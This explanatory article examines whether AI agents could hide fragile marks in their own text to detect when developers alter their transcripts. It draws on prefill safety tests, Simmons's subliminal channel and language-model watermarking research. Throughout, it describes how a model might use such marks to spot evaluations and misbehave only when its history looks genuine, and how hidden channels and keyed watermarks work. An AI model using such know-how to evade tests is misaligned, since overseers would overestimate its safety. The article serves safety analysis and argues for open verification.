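# Hidden marks by which AI agents could check their own transcripts

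## How an AI agent reads its own history, and what a hidden mark would add

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it, one word or part of a word at a time. An AI agent is a language model working on a task with many steps. It writes out its reasoning, calls tools such as a web browser or a code editor, reads the results and continues. The agent's transcript is the record of its messages, reasoning and tool calls, which the software around the model feeds back to the model at every step.

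Self-authentication by hidden marks is a hypothetical behaviour in which a model leaves a pattern in its output that other readers would not notice, then later uses it to check whether anyone has altered its transcript. This matters to AI safety because developers alter transcripts, sometimes to test how a model behaves. A model that could identify the altered transcripts might behave well in those and badly everywhere else.

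The model has nothing but the transcript to go on. Its weights, the numbers that training fixes, stay the same from one call to the next and hold no trace of the last one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the service as stateless by default: the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. An agent on its fiftieth step reads the text of the forty-nine before it and continues. If somebody has cut step twelve, or rewritten it, the model works from the new version and has no private memory to compare it with. (A feature in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold a conversation for a few minutes between requests, but that store too sits outside the model.)

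The label that marks a message as the model's does not reliably show who wrote it either. Anthropic tells developers that earlier messages with this label need not come from Claude, since developers can write them themselves.

### Why transcripts change

Most changes to an agent's transcript are routine maintenance. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks exceed it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary written by Claude. This also keeps the text short, which helps because the quality of responses falls as a conversation grows. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a system that clears the oldest tool results once the conversation passes a certain length, leaving a placeholder to show the model that something was removed. A newer version of the document adds a way to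 clear old reasoning as well. An agent that has worked for hours may therefore be reading a mix of original text, summary and placeholders, even though nobody has tried to deceive it.

Security is another reason. Agents read web pages and emails written by strangers, who can plant instructions there for the agent to obey. Developers want to keep this injected text from reaching the model, or to remove it once they find it. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, would attach a short code, visible in the transcript, to each prompt. The code would be computed from the prompt's origin, content and metadata, so that software could reject a prompt whose code no longer matches.

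Safety tests give a model the strongest reason to care about edits. Many of them use a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators use prefills to see how a model continues text it would not have produced itself, and so to uncover behaviour that ordinary questions miss. In one test, the evaluator writes a history in which the model has already begun some gross misconduct, and watches whether the model carries on. Newer Claude models do not accept the simplest kind of prefill, in which the developer writes the opening of a reply and the model finishes it, but they still accept invented turns earlier in the conversation. Some safety measures also replace an untrusted model's outputs while it works.

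### Checksums, signatures and watermarks

Steganography means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content so that its presence goes unnoticed. A holiday postcard does this if the first letters of its lines spell out a meeting place. Encryption, by contrast, hides what a message says but not that it exists. *How dangerous is encoded reasoning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes steganography as involving a sender and a receiver. In self-authentication, the same model is both, at different times.

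A checksum is a short value, computed from a text, that usually changes when the text does. For example, the last digit of a bank card number is a checksum of the other digits. A payment page recomputes it to catch most typing errors. This doesn't stop a forger, who can change the other digits and compute a new last digit using the same public rule.

A message authentication code closes that gap with a secret key, which is needed both to compute the code and to verify it. Suppose a café and its baker agree on a secret number, and every order ends with a figure calculated from the order and that number. A rival who changes forty rolls to four hundred cannot supply the matching figure. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes the general check, in which the verifier runs the same computation on the message with their own copy of the key and sees whether the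 result matches. Anyone who can verify a code can also forge one, because verifying and computing it use the same key.

A digital signature is a value that the signer makes with a private key and that anyone can verify with the matching public key. Someone who has only the public key can't make a signature. A phone, for example, can confirm that an update came from the manufacturer before installing it, but it can't sign an update as the manufacturer.

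A watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text that shows where the text came from. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" could come next, and normally a random number determines which. With the watermark on, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. One such choice proves nothing, but over a long passage, someone with the key can see that the choices match the key.

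Marks also differ in whether they survive edits. A fragile mark breaks when the text changes, so it can show alteration, while a robust mark survives changes and shows only origin. Claude's watermark is robust. Anthropic expects it to survive light editing and disappear only when someone rewrites the text completely. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that people may have modified marked text, or combined it with other material, after Claude produced it. A model that somehow found its provider's watermark in its own transcript could conclude that a Claude model had probably written much of it, but could not tell from the watermark whether a sentence was missing.

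Self-authentication therefore needs a fragile mark, but one that is too fragile is useless. Visible signatures have the same problem. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026), a study of attackers who alter a model's replies on their way to an agent, tested signatures covering different parts of each reply on 439 tampering cases from a set of programming problems. Signatures that covered the surrounding prose rejected every reply that a program had merely reformatted, while those that left out the fields the agent acts on caught none of the tampering. The study's solution was to sign only those fields, in a standardised form.

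Other work builds tolerance for edits into the mark itself. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026), each block of text can carry a signature on the block before it, and the verifier rejects the whole chain after a single failure. Passing the check guarantees that the text is close to something the model produced, but not necessarily identical. Even a small edit can change the meaning greatly, such as removing "not" from an instruction.

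### Four things a model would have to do

The risk is a chain, and it breaks if any link fails.

1. **Compute a mark.** The mark has to depend on the words around it, or an editor could change the words and leave the mark standing. A person would hand this job to a computer. An agent that did so would leave the tool call in its transcript for anyone to read, so it would have to do the arithmetic inside its own processing, while also writing a sensible answer.

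2. **Share a secret with its later self.** Without a secret, anyone who worked out the rule could edit the text and redo the mark. A secret written openly into the transcript is no secret from the person editing it. The likeliest place for one is the weights, which every copy of the model has in common, whereas for the signatures that AI providers openly attach to reasoning blocks the key sits, as *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* infers from experiments, with the provider.

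3. **Have the mark survive normal handling.** A summary discards the original wording, and any mark in the wording goes with it. Clearing an old tool result might break a mark computed over the whole history while leaving one computed over a single paragraph intact.

4. **Read the mark back and act on it.** The later model has to find the pattern, repeat the computation, and then behave differently because of the answer.

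A model may find it as hard to check a hidden mark as to compute one. *Being honest with AIs*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers whether people could prove their identity to a model with a private key. Its author knows of no cryptographic scheme that a language model could verify in a forward pass (a single run of the network), and expects that a model would need outside tools. A model checking its own earlier signature would have to do much the same arithmetic. This is a reason to doubt that models could use strong cryptography unaided, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could use a crude private code, which would be easier to compute and also easier for someone else to discover.

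A broken mark is ambiguous, because routine compaction and a safety test would both break it. A badly behaved model could still use the mark by treating every break as a possible test and behaving well until it saw an intact mark. False alarms would make it miss some chances to misbehave, but they wouldn't expose it.

An intact mark authenticates only the model's own words, so an evaluator who leaves those words alone and invents the emails, files and tool results around them would pass the check every time. Hidden marks would therefore threaten tests that rewrite the model's side of the history, but would do little against tests that invent only the surrounding material. The mark also cannot show whether the end of the transcript has been removed. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on models that store information in their own outputs, that a model re-reading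 old text cannot tell whether it has the latest version. A developer could cut a transcript back to an earlier point and restart the agent from there, and the remaining marks would still check out.

### Who would gain from it

A hidden mark would give an untrusted model a way to misbehave only when its history looks genuine. Wang and colleagues warn that a model able to recognise tampering, by whatever means, could hide its scheming during an evaluation and learn something about the safety measures around it. Its developers would see good behaviour in the test and overestimate how safe the model was. Some models can already spot some edits from style and content alone, but they are guessing, and a better imitation of the model's style would fool them. A keyed mark would still expose an edit that imitated the style perfectly.

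An honest model also has realistic reasons to check its own transcript. *Rewriting the Response Path* studies tampering that happens between the AI provider and the agent. In one example, the attacker rewrites a field in the model's reply, the agent applies the change as its own, and a bug enters the software while all the developer's checks still pass. A model that could recognise words forged under its name would be safer to use.

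Humans control what an AI remembers and perceives, as a Redwood Research essay observes, and often test models in made-up scenarios, so it would be reasonable for an AI to distrust what it reads. This could be a problem in practice if, for example, a company offered to pay a model for evidence that the model's goals conflict with the company's. The model might suspect another experiment, in which the payment would never arrive, and keep quiet. The essay's main remedies are promises by the company, including a promise to use a fixed phrase only when it is telling the truth.

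None of this requires the mark to be hidden. If the forger is an outsider, an open signature works better because the developer can check it too. Secrecy helps an honest model only when the suspected forger is its own operator, who could remove an open mark or sign a false history with a key the operator holds. The model is then in a similar position to the prisoners in cryptographer Gustavus Simmons's 1983 problem, who have to authenticate letters that their warden can rewrite. But an operator who edits transcripts to test a model has legitimate reasons, and a model that secretly defeated the test would remove the means of finding out whether it was honest. There is a fair case for letting models verify their history, but only through open verification on terms that the people responsible for them have agreed to.

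### Whether anyone has observed it

Searches of the research literature and the web up to October 2026 found no case of a model using hidden marks to authenticate its own transcript, and no direct proposal for such a scheme, though such work may exist. The available evidence comes from studies that each address one requirement of the scheme, such as whether models can hide information in text, whether they notice edits, or whether hidden marks survive rewriting. Evidence that one requirement can be met does not show that the others can.

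The closest thing to a proposal is a LessWrong discussion, *Can AIs be shown their messages aren't tampered with*, which leaves the problem open. The questioner is building a collection of notes that AI systems can write and consult in later sessions, and worries that the systems cannot trust the notes because the questioner can alter them. Signing the notes would help only if the questioner did not hold the key, and the questioner knows of no way for a model to create a key and retrieve it later without the user being able to extract it. One reply suggests dividing the power to sign among several parties, possibly including other AIs, that would find it hard to conspire. Another suggestion is a timestamp backed by so much computing work that no ordinary user could fake it, though its proposer admits that current models could not verify any of this and that an attacker could fake the models'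 reasoning.

*Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) demonstrates a toy model that writes text carrying a message authentication code. The model has 12,648 trainable parameters and writes in a fixed grammar, and the researchers designed both the code and the verifier that checks it. They did not test editing, paraphrase or open-ended language, all of which an agent's transcript would involve.

Some signatures occur without anyone designing them. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* shows that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words lie on a geometric surface specific to that model, so someone who knows the surface can recognise the model's output. An ordinary transcript omits the probabilities, so it loses this signature. *LLM Self-Recognition* reports that models can reliably recognise their own text, and that researchers can add a recoverable signature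 by steering a model's internal activity. That work aims to identify which model wrote a text, and does not show whether anyone has changed it since.

Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi come closest to studying this behaviour. They use the term "implicit memory" for a model's ability to encode information in its outputs and recover it when those outputs come back as input. In their experiment, models had to keep a hidden tally of eight signs of financial distress across separate conversations and recommend an invented cryptocurrency once the tally was full. Reasoning models working from written instructions carried the tally forward and updated it without error in 52 to 81 percent of cases. Small open models that the researchers had trained for the task did so in 89 to 91 percent. So models can leave information for a later call and act on it when it returns. But the researchers supplied the encoding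 every time, and the tally recorded facts about a user rather than serving as a check on the text that carried it.

Salem and colleagues distinguish this induced memory from an organic kind, which would arise without anyone asking for it, and they do not claim that today's models have it. They expect the pressure towards organic memory to come from long tasks in which a model keeps revising its own work, because a compact note to itself could help it stay consistent. Such pressure would reward remembering, but self-authentication would also need a setting in which a model did better by noticing that its words had changed.

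## Simmons's prisoners: authenticating messages that a warden can rewrite

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, imagined two accomplices in a crime who are locked in cells far apart and want to plan an escape. Their only messengers work for the warden, who can read their messages, change them or make up new ones, so the prisoners have good reason to check whether anyone has changed their words.

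The warden allows the letters because he hopes to trick at least one prisoner with a forgery. He also suspects a plot, so he insists on reading everything. The prisoners expect forgeries, so they refuse to write unless each can check that a letter came from the other. They accept some risk that the warden will fool them, since they can't coordinate without letters.

Real wardens have used such forgeries. *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) recounts that in 1586 the English secret police added a postscript to a letter from Mary Queen of Scots to the leader of a plot to kill Elizabeth I, asking for the names of the six men who were to carry it out. With a way to authenticate the letter, he could have seen that Mary had not written the postscript.

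According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons's prison story was a ruse to interest academics in arms control problems that were still classified. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the work to 1978, when the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each report would carry a digital signature that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge.

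ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes the plan in more detail. Trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos, and a sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile" through a cryptographic module that the Soviets had built. Simmons saw that the module could secretly send the silo's location along with its answer. The US National Security Agency thought this possible in theory but easy to prevent. The history is a little uncertain, as one reader of the site doubts that the treaty in question limited Minuteman missiles at all. The United States never used the system because, according to Simmons, it cost too much.

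### A check that the warden can read

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how the prisoners could authenticate a letter that the warden can read. The sender adds some bits (zeros and ones) that the receiver expects. In Simmons's example, the sender adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits together, so that nobody can cut the zeros off a genuine letter and attach them to a false one. The receiver decrypts the text and accepts it if it ends in 16 zeros.

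The warden has the decryption key, so he can read each letter before he passes it on, but he doesn't have the separate encryption key. If the prisoners used a single key for both, he couldn't have it until the exchange was over, because he could use it to forge letters.

Without the encryption key, the warden has to guess. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible texts, 2⁴⁸ decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros, so a guess succeeds once in 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. A warden with a computer could do better by decrypting random texts in private until one passed, although he couldn't choose what it said. Real systems therefore need many more bits.

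Simmons (1985), in *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory*, shows that in any scheme a forger's chance of success is at least the share of possible texts that the receiver would accept, since the forger can always pick one at random. The defence is to make that share tiny and to scatter the acceptable texts, as fragile marks require, so that seeing one doesn't help the forger find another. Robust marks need the opposite arrangement, used in error-correcting codes for noisy lines, which keeps the most likely damaged versions of a message close to the original so that the receiver can recover it.

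### Turning authentication bits into a hidden channel

Now suppose the sender has two secret encryption keys, and the warden's one decryption key undoes both. Each letter then has two possible encrypted versions. The warden decrypts either version and finds only an innocent letter. The receiver, who knows both encryption keys, encrypts the letter again with each to see which version arrived. If one version stands for 0 and the other for 1, the prisoners have passed one secret bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

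The channel weakens the authentication. The receiver now has to accept two versions of every letter, which doubles the forger's chance of hitting an acceptable text. To hide more, the prisoners need more versions: *l* hidden bits take 2ˡ of them. If the message has *m* bits and the authentication has *r*, the forger's chance becomes

2ᵐ⁺ˡ / 2ᵐ⁺ʳ = 1 / 2ʳ⁻ˡ

Of the *r* authentication bits, *l* now carry hidden content and the other *r* − *l* still protect against forgery. The visible letter stays the same.

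With *r* = 20 and *l* = 0, a forger's guess succeeds one time in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If the prisoners raise *l* to 8, each letter can carry any one of 256 secret messages, but a guess now succeeds one time in 2¹², or 4,096, which makes the forger's odds 256 times better. If they used all 20 bits for hidden content, the receiver would have to accept every text, and the check would detect no forgeries.

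Simmons's first secure example could not carry much hidden information, but digital signature schemes that other cryptographers published soon afterwards had room for more. In two of them, about a third of each signed transmission carried the message, a third authenticated it and a third was unused, so Simmons could hide a second message in the unused third without weakening the authentication. This works because the signer picks a fresh random number for every signature and can replace it with a hidden message. A receiver who knows the signer's private key can recover the hidden message. John Pollard broke one of the schemes within a week of Simmons's talk, but the idea didn't depend on that scheme. By 1998, Simmons reported, the most popular signature schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits, up from a couple at the start.

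### Wardens who reword

Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* distinguishes passive wardens from active ones. A passive warden reads the letters and raises the alarm if he finds something hidden. An active warden alters the letters to destroy whatever might be hidden, even if he has found nothing. Simmons's warden also alters letters, but he does so to deceive, whereas Anderson's active warden may want the visible meaning to arrive intact.

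Wartime censors altered messages much as Simmons's warden can. According to Anderson, censors in the US post office during the Second World War deleted the X's that lovers put in letters, moved the hands of watches and replaced loose stamps and blank paper. They also reworded telegrams, an early form of paraphrasing that kept the meaning but destroyed any code that depended on the exact words.

A censor once changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" Anderson places this in the United States in the Second World War, but the story must be older, because Futility Closet (2016) reprints it from the June 1917 issue of *American Printer*. In that account, a British censor changed the word on a hunch in a telegram going from Sweden to New York, and the same censor later handled the reply.

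The anecdote has no names, and its teller did not know what "dead" stood for. If there was a code, the censor's change garbled it, but the recipient noticed that something was wrong and had to ask, which gave the code away. A model that noticed a changed word in its transcript wouldn't need to ask anyone.

Anderson also imagines a letter writer who uses a secret key to derive one bit from each sentence and rewrites any sentence that gives the wrong bit. About half the sentences would need rewriting. A censor who then changed "is able to" to "can" would have an even chance of flipping that sentence's bit, even without knowing the sentence carried one.

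An active warden can sometimes close a hidden channel completely. According to Anderson, he can do this if he understands the medium at least as well as the prisoners do and the hidden part separates cleanly from the visible part, so that he can overwrite it with noise. If the two parts cannot be separated cleanly, he can add only as much noise as the visible message can tolerate. If the prisoners use a secret key to choose where the hidden bits go, he can only slow their hidden communication.

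A slow channel is still useful for sending a hidden message, because the sender can repeat the message. Repetition can't rescue a fragile mark in the same way. If the warden reworded every letter, the marks would be broken on genuine and forged letters alike, and the prisoners couldn't use them to tell the two apart.

### Signatures with no room for a hidden message

Rewording a message to remove a hidden channel in its signature would invalidate the signature. The arms negotiators needed reports that the other side could authenticate but that carried no hidden information. The hidden channel exists because the sender alone makes choices that are supposed to be random, so Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed that an active warden add randomness of his own.

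In this scheme, the sender proves that a letter is genuine by answering random questions from the receiver. Each answer passes through the warden, who checks that it is valid and then combines it with a random number of his own. This keeps the answer valid but removes any pattern the sender put there. The receiver can still tell who sent the letter, and the warden still can't forge one. The receiver could also hide messages to the sender in the questions, so a fuller version has the warden randomise the questions too.

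Desmedt's signatures use the same idea. The sender first commits to a number by giving the warden an encrypted copy, so the sender can't change it later. The warden then supplies a random number, and the signature has to use the product of the two. The warden checks this before passing the signature on.

A sender can still convey one bit by deliberately giving a bad answer, which makes the warden stop the exchange, but the warden sees this happen. The sender could also hide a little information in the public key when first publishing it, or in the timing of messages, which needs separate protection. The scheme doesn't change the letter's text, so prisoners could still use a code they had agreed on beforehand, such as "aunt" for "rope". Desmedt only sketches the security proofs and concedes that the signature version is less practical.

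Authentication does not require a hidden channel. A developer who wanted to give a model a verifiable history could in principle use signatures in which the model could not hide a message, though it could still hide one in many places in its prose.

### A model writing to its later self

A model on a long task is like both prisoners. The developer is like the warden because it wants to read everything and sometimes needs the model to treat a forgery as genuine.

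To read a message hidden in a signature, the receiver needs the sender's private key, and anyone with that key can also forge the sender's letters. The prisoners might hesitate to trust each other that far, but this is less of a problem for a model checking its own transcripts, because it would only have to trust itself.

The analogy fails because the prisoners agree on a key before they are locked up, whereas a model can never share one with its later self in private. Reading a key out of the weights might be very hard, but the developer can also run the model and see what it does.

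Cryptographers have found ways for two parties to exchange hidden messages without meeting first, but these don't help the model much. Anderson showed that a sender can hide a message for someone who has only published a public key. *Public Key Steganography* gives provably secure methods for doing this, and for two parties to agree on a secret key through innocent-looking messages. Each party still needs somewhere private to keep a secret, which a model lacks. The warden can also use the public key, so it doesn't show who wrote a message.

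The prisoners also authenticate their messages openly, with the warden's permission, and hide only the extra content. A signature normally looks random, so a random-looking message hidden in one attracts no attention. Anderson suggests that a purist might trust only this kind of channel against a warden cleverer than the sender.

A model would have to hide the authentication itself, and it has no block of random-looking bits to hide it in. It would have to put the mark in its word choices, and the developer might be able to describe the model's normal choices more accurately than the model can. Cryptographers have since proved that hidden messages can be undetectable under standard assumptions, but a model would still need to carry out such a scheme without help.

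The mark could be small, however, because it would only have to show whether the text had changed, whereas Simmons's prisoners needed their hidden channel to carry a plan. With 8 bits that depended on the whole text, an edit by someone who didn't know about the mark would have a 1 in 256 chance of passing.

The warden has one receiver, who becomes more suspicious after catching a forgery. A developer who suspected a mark could instead show thousands of differently worded forgeries to fresh copies of the model, which retain nothing from earlier attempts. Against 12 bits of authentication, one forgery should pass after about 4,096 attempts on average. The developer would need to recognise which forgery had worked, and could do so if the model misbehaved only when it treated its history as genuine.

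## Text watermarks that only a key holder can check

A model could hide a mark in its prose only through its choice of words, and watermarking researchers have found several ways to do that.

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Separate software, called the sampler, then draws one word at random according to those probabilities. In a watermark like Claude's, a secret key influences the draw, and a detector with the same key counts how often the words match the key.

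### Counting the agreement

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed. Before drawing each word, the sampler combines the key with the previous word to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. "Hot" might be green after "was" and red after "very". The split looks random, but anyone with the key can repeat it. The sampler then makes every green word a little more likely.

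The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. It rebuilds the list for each word and counts the green ones. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, and *G* of the text's *T* words are green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the number of green words minus the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, which is how much that count typically varies at random.

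Take a text of 200 words and a green list that holds a quarter of the vocabulary. Unmarked text would have 50 green words on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, then z = 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9, and an unmarked text would do as well only about once in 450,000 tries. A 50-word text with the same share of green words would have 20 where chance predicts 12.5, giving a z of 2.4. About one unmarked text in 70 would match that, so the detector couldn't conclude much. (These odds treat the words as independent, which is wrong for a text that repeats itself.)

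### What "undetectable" means

A green list makes some words more common than the model would have made them. This can lower the quality of the text, and someone without the key could notice the change by comparing enough samples with the original model's. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) describes a way to plant a watermark without any detectable change.

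The scheme treats text as a string of bits, since about 17 bits are enough to number every word or word-piece in GPT-4's vocabulary. For each bit, the sampler has a secret number *u*, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The model gives the bit a probability *p* of being 1, and the sampler writes 1 if *u* is at most *p*, and 0 otherwise. A 1 therefore comes up with probability exactly *p*, as it would without a watermark.

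Someone who knows the secret numbers can still see the connection, because a 1 tends to go with a low *u* and a 0 with a high one. The detector gives each 1 a score of ln(1/*u*) and each 0 a score of ln(1/(1 − *u*)). Unmarked text averages 1 per bit. Marked text averages

1 + ln 2 × H

where *H* is the entropy of the choice, a measure in bits of how uncertain it was. An even choice between 0 and 1 has an entropy of 1 bit and an average score of 1.69. If the model was 99 percent sure, the entropy is only 0.08 bits and the average score is 1.06, so the mark barely shows.

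If the secret numbers were fixed, the model would give the same answer every time someone repeated a prompt, which would expose the scheme. So the sampler starts each reply with ordinary random draws. Once this opening contains enough entropy that it will almost certainly never recur, the sampler feeds it and the key into a function whose outputs look random. It uses those outputs as the secret numbers for the rest of the reply. The detector tries each possible opening in turn.

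The proof makes the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A tester can send any prompts to the original model and to a second system, which is either the same model or its watermarked version. The watermark is "undetectable" if no feasible amount of computing lets the tester tell which one the second system is, except with a negligible advantage over guessing. The tester may know everything about the scheme except the key.

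The text must also contain enough entropy. A reply's entropy is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a reply the model would give one time in 1,024 has 10 bits. Christ and colleagues prove that their detector will almost never miss a text whose entropy is at least some constant times λ√*L*, where λ is the length of the key and *L* the length of the text. A text four times as long therefore needs only twice the entropy, but ordinary prose of that length has about four times as much, so any sufficiently long piece of prose has enough.

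Neither this scheme nor any other undetectable one can mark short or predictable replies, because someone could notice a change in how often a common reply appears. This seriously limits the scheme's use for agents, whose transcripts contain a lot of code, file names and tool calls in a strict format. An agent that writes many short messages might also finish most of them before they contain enough entropy for the marking to start.

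Another theorem in the paper shows how to remove any undetectable watermark from the output of a model that lets users supply the start of its reply. The user requests the text one piece at a time, supplying everything written so far with each request. The resulting text is practically indistinguishable from the unmarked model's. A developer who runs the model can do this at any time.

### Hiding a message or a signature

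A reader who checks a watermark learns only whether the text carries it. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) extends the scheme to hide a message of the sender's choice. If each possible message had its own key, the reader would have to try over a million keys for a 20-bit message, so Zamir hides one bit at a time. The secret numbers depend on the bit as well as the key, and the reader scores the text for both 0 and 1 until one score crosses a threshold. The next bit begins at that point. The sampler can compute the same scores as it writes, so it can detect when the reader will get a bit wrong and repair the mistake with an error-correcting code.

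In Zamir's example, the open model Llama 2 writes an email asking a professor for an easier exam, and the text hides the initials "OZ" in 10 bits. The hidden message can grow in proportion to the length of the text, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. Zamir suggests hiding the user's name or the time, and warns that a model running offline could leak internal information to anyone who later saw its replies.

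The hidden message could also be a checksum of earlier messages, so this scheme comes closest of these to meeting the requirements for self-authentication. However, Zamir's encoding doesn't survive editing well, and the reader still needs the secret key.

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, wanted a mark that anyone could check. They give the example of a company accused in court of generating inappropriate text. The court could not reasonably rely on the company to say whether the text carries its watermark. But if the company published its secret key, anyone could add the watermark to any text. A digital signature avoids both problems because anyone can use the public key to verify a signature, but not to create one.

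The model writes a short opening in the normal way. The sampler signs it with the private key and hides the signature in the text that follows. To do this, the model drafts the next 16 or 32 characters, and the sampler runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking value. If the value matches the next bit or two of the signature, the sampler keeps the draft. If not, the sampler discards it and the model drafts another. Hiding two bits at a time takes four drafts on average.

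Sometimes there is only one plausible next word. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex". Fairoze and colleagues therefore add an error-correcting code, which lets the sampler leave up to two mismatches in place but raises the number of hidden bits from 328 to 360.

The signature took up about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with 16-character drafts and about 2,000 with 32-character ones. GPT-4 Turbo's quality scores did not differ clearly between the marked and unmarked text. This is fairly weak evidence, since the scores varied widely within every method, but it is consistent with the proof that the marked text is indistinguishable from unmarked text without the public key.

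### Origin and integrity

Suppose somebody deletes the word "not" from an instruction in the 200-word text with 80 green words. The deletion removes one word from the count and may change the colour of the word that followed "not". In the worst case, 78 of the remaining 199 words are green, and z falls from 4.9 to 4.6. The detector still reports a watermark, even though the instruction now means the opposite.

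Watermark designers see this tolerance as a strength, because it lets them identify AI text that someone has tidied up or partly disguised. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks for Language Models*, built an undetectable watermark that survives insertions, substitutions and deletions affecting a constant fraction of the text.

The signature that Fairoze and colleagues embed is more fragile. The hash of each draft depends on all the drafts before it in the same signature, so changing an early word scrambles most of the bits that follow. But their detector accepts a text if it finds one valid signature anywhere in it. If a long text carried ten signatures, an editor could rewrite nine of the signed passages and the text would still pass. A stricter detector could require every signature to be valid, but an agent's messages are often too short to hold even one.

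*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* explains why no scheme can have both full robustness and a strict signature. A strict signature treats any altered text as a forgery, while a robust watermark has to accept some altered texts. The paper partly addresses this conflict with a property it calls recoverability. When someone submits an edited text, the detector also returns the original passage it came from, so the reader can compare the two and see what changed.

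A model with such a detector could identify exactly which of its words someone had replaced. The construction covers substitutions but not insertions or deletions, so it would not help with a missing step. It is also mathematical, not a working tool. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), earlier research has shown that a watermark can in principle be robust, unforgeable and publicly checkable, but that building one is intractable until hidden marks survive edits better.

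### Who holds the key

In all these schemes, the sampler holds the key. The model supplies the probabilities and later receives the chosen word as ordinary text. If its provider watermarks its output, the model can't check the watermark any better than a person without the key can.

A model also can't simply take over the sampler's job. The longer 2023 version of *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* contrasts the scheme with older steganography, in which the encoder could only request samples and could not measure their entropy. Christ and colleagues' sampler has access to the exact probabilities, so it can determine when it is safe to start marking. A model computes those probabilities, but the sampler draws the word afterwards. To control which word was drawn, the model would have to give nearly all the probability to the word that fitted the mark. A developer who recorded the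 probabilities might then notice that some were strangely lopsided.

The undetectability theorem assumes that the tester lacks the key, so it would not protect such a model from its developer, who has the weights that contain the key.

### Training a watermark into the weights

Gu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to produce watermarked text with an ordinary sampler. They used Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters. One method trained the model to match the probabilities a watermarking sampler would have used, and the other trained it on 640,000 samples of watermarked text. Each trained model then wrote 5,000 passages of 200 tokens, and the researchers ran the usual detector on them with the key.

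They tried the green list and a scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which the sampler picks the word with the best combination of probability and a keyed random score. (They also tested a third scheme, which uses a fixed sequence of secret numbers, and the models learned its simplest form well.) The table gives the median p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high. Smaller values mean a clearer mark, and the median for an untrained model was 0.5.

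| Scheme | Earlier tokens that set the rule | Watermarking sampler | Trained on probabilities | Trained on samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green list | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Aaronson | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Aaronson | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Aaronson | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |

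A model's weights can encode a keyed rule well enough for a detector to find it in 200 tokens. But the models learned the rule much less well when it depended on more of the preceding text. If the rule depends on no earlier tokens, the model only has to learn to prefer certain words, and that preference would stay the same however someone edited the text around them. A mark that revealed edits would have to depend on the surrounding words, probably far more than four of them.

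When Gu and colleagues trained for five times as long and on more data, the median p-value for the two-token green list fell from 0.1 to 0.012, and they saw no sign of the improvement levelling off. Llama 2 7B is also small and old by the standards of 2026, so its difficulties are weak evidence of what the largest current models could learn.

Further training on ordinary text removed the learned watermarks. Developers often train models further, so a mark that gave the model no advantage in training might not last. However, the marks were still detectable after random edits to 20 to 30 percent of the tokens.

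Gu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to forge another's watermark. They trained Alpaca, a less cautious model, on watermarked answers from Llama 2-Chat, which refused every harmful request in their test. The resulting model answered 71 percent of the harmful requests, and the median p-value for the watermark in those answers was 0.002, so a detector might well have attributed them to Llama 2-Chat.

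A developer who wanted to fool a model that has a watermark in its weights might not need to train a forger. The developer could ask the same model to write the false passage, which would then carry the watermark. To prevent this, the model would have to use its watermark selectively or tie each passage to the conversation it belonged to, and the models in these experiments did neither.

The experiments show that a model can be trained to write a watermark, but people chose the rule and the key, so they don't show that a model can invent one. A separate program did the checking, and nobody tested whether the model could recognise its own watermark.

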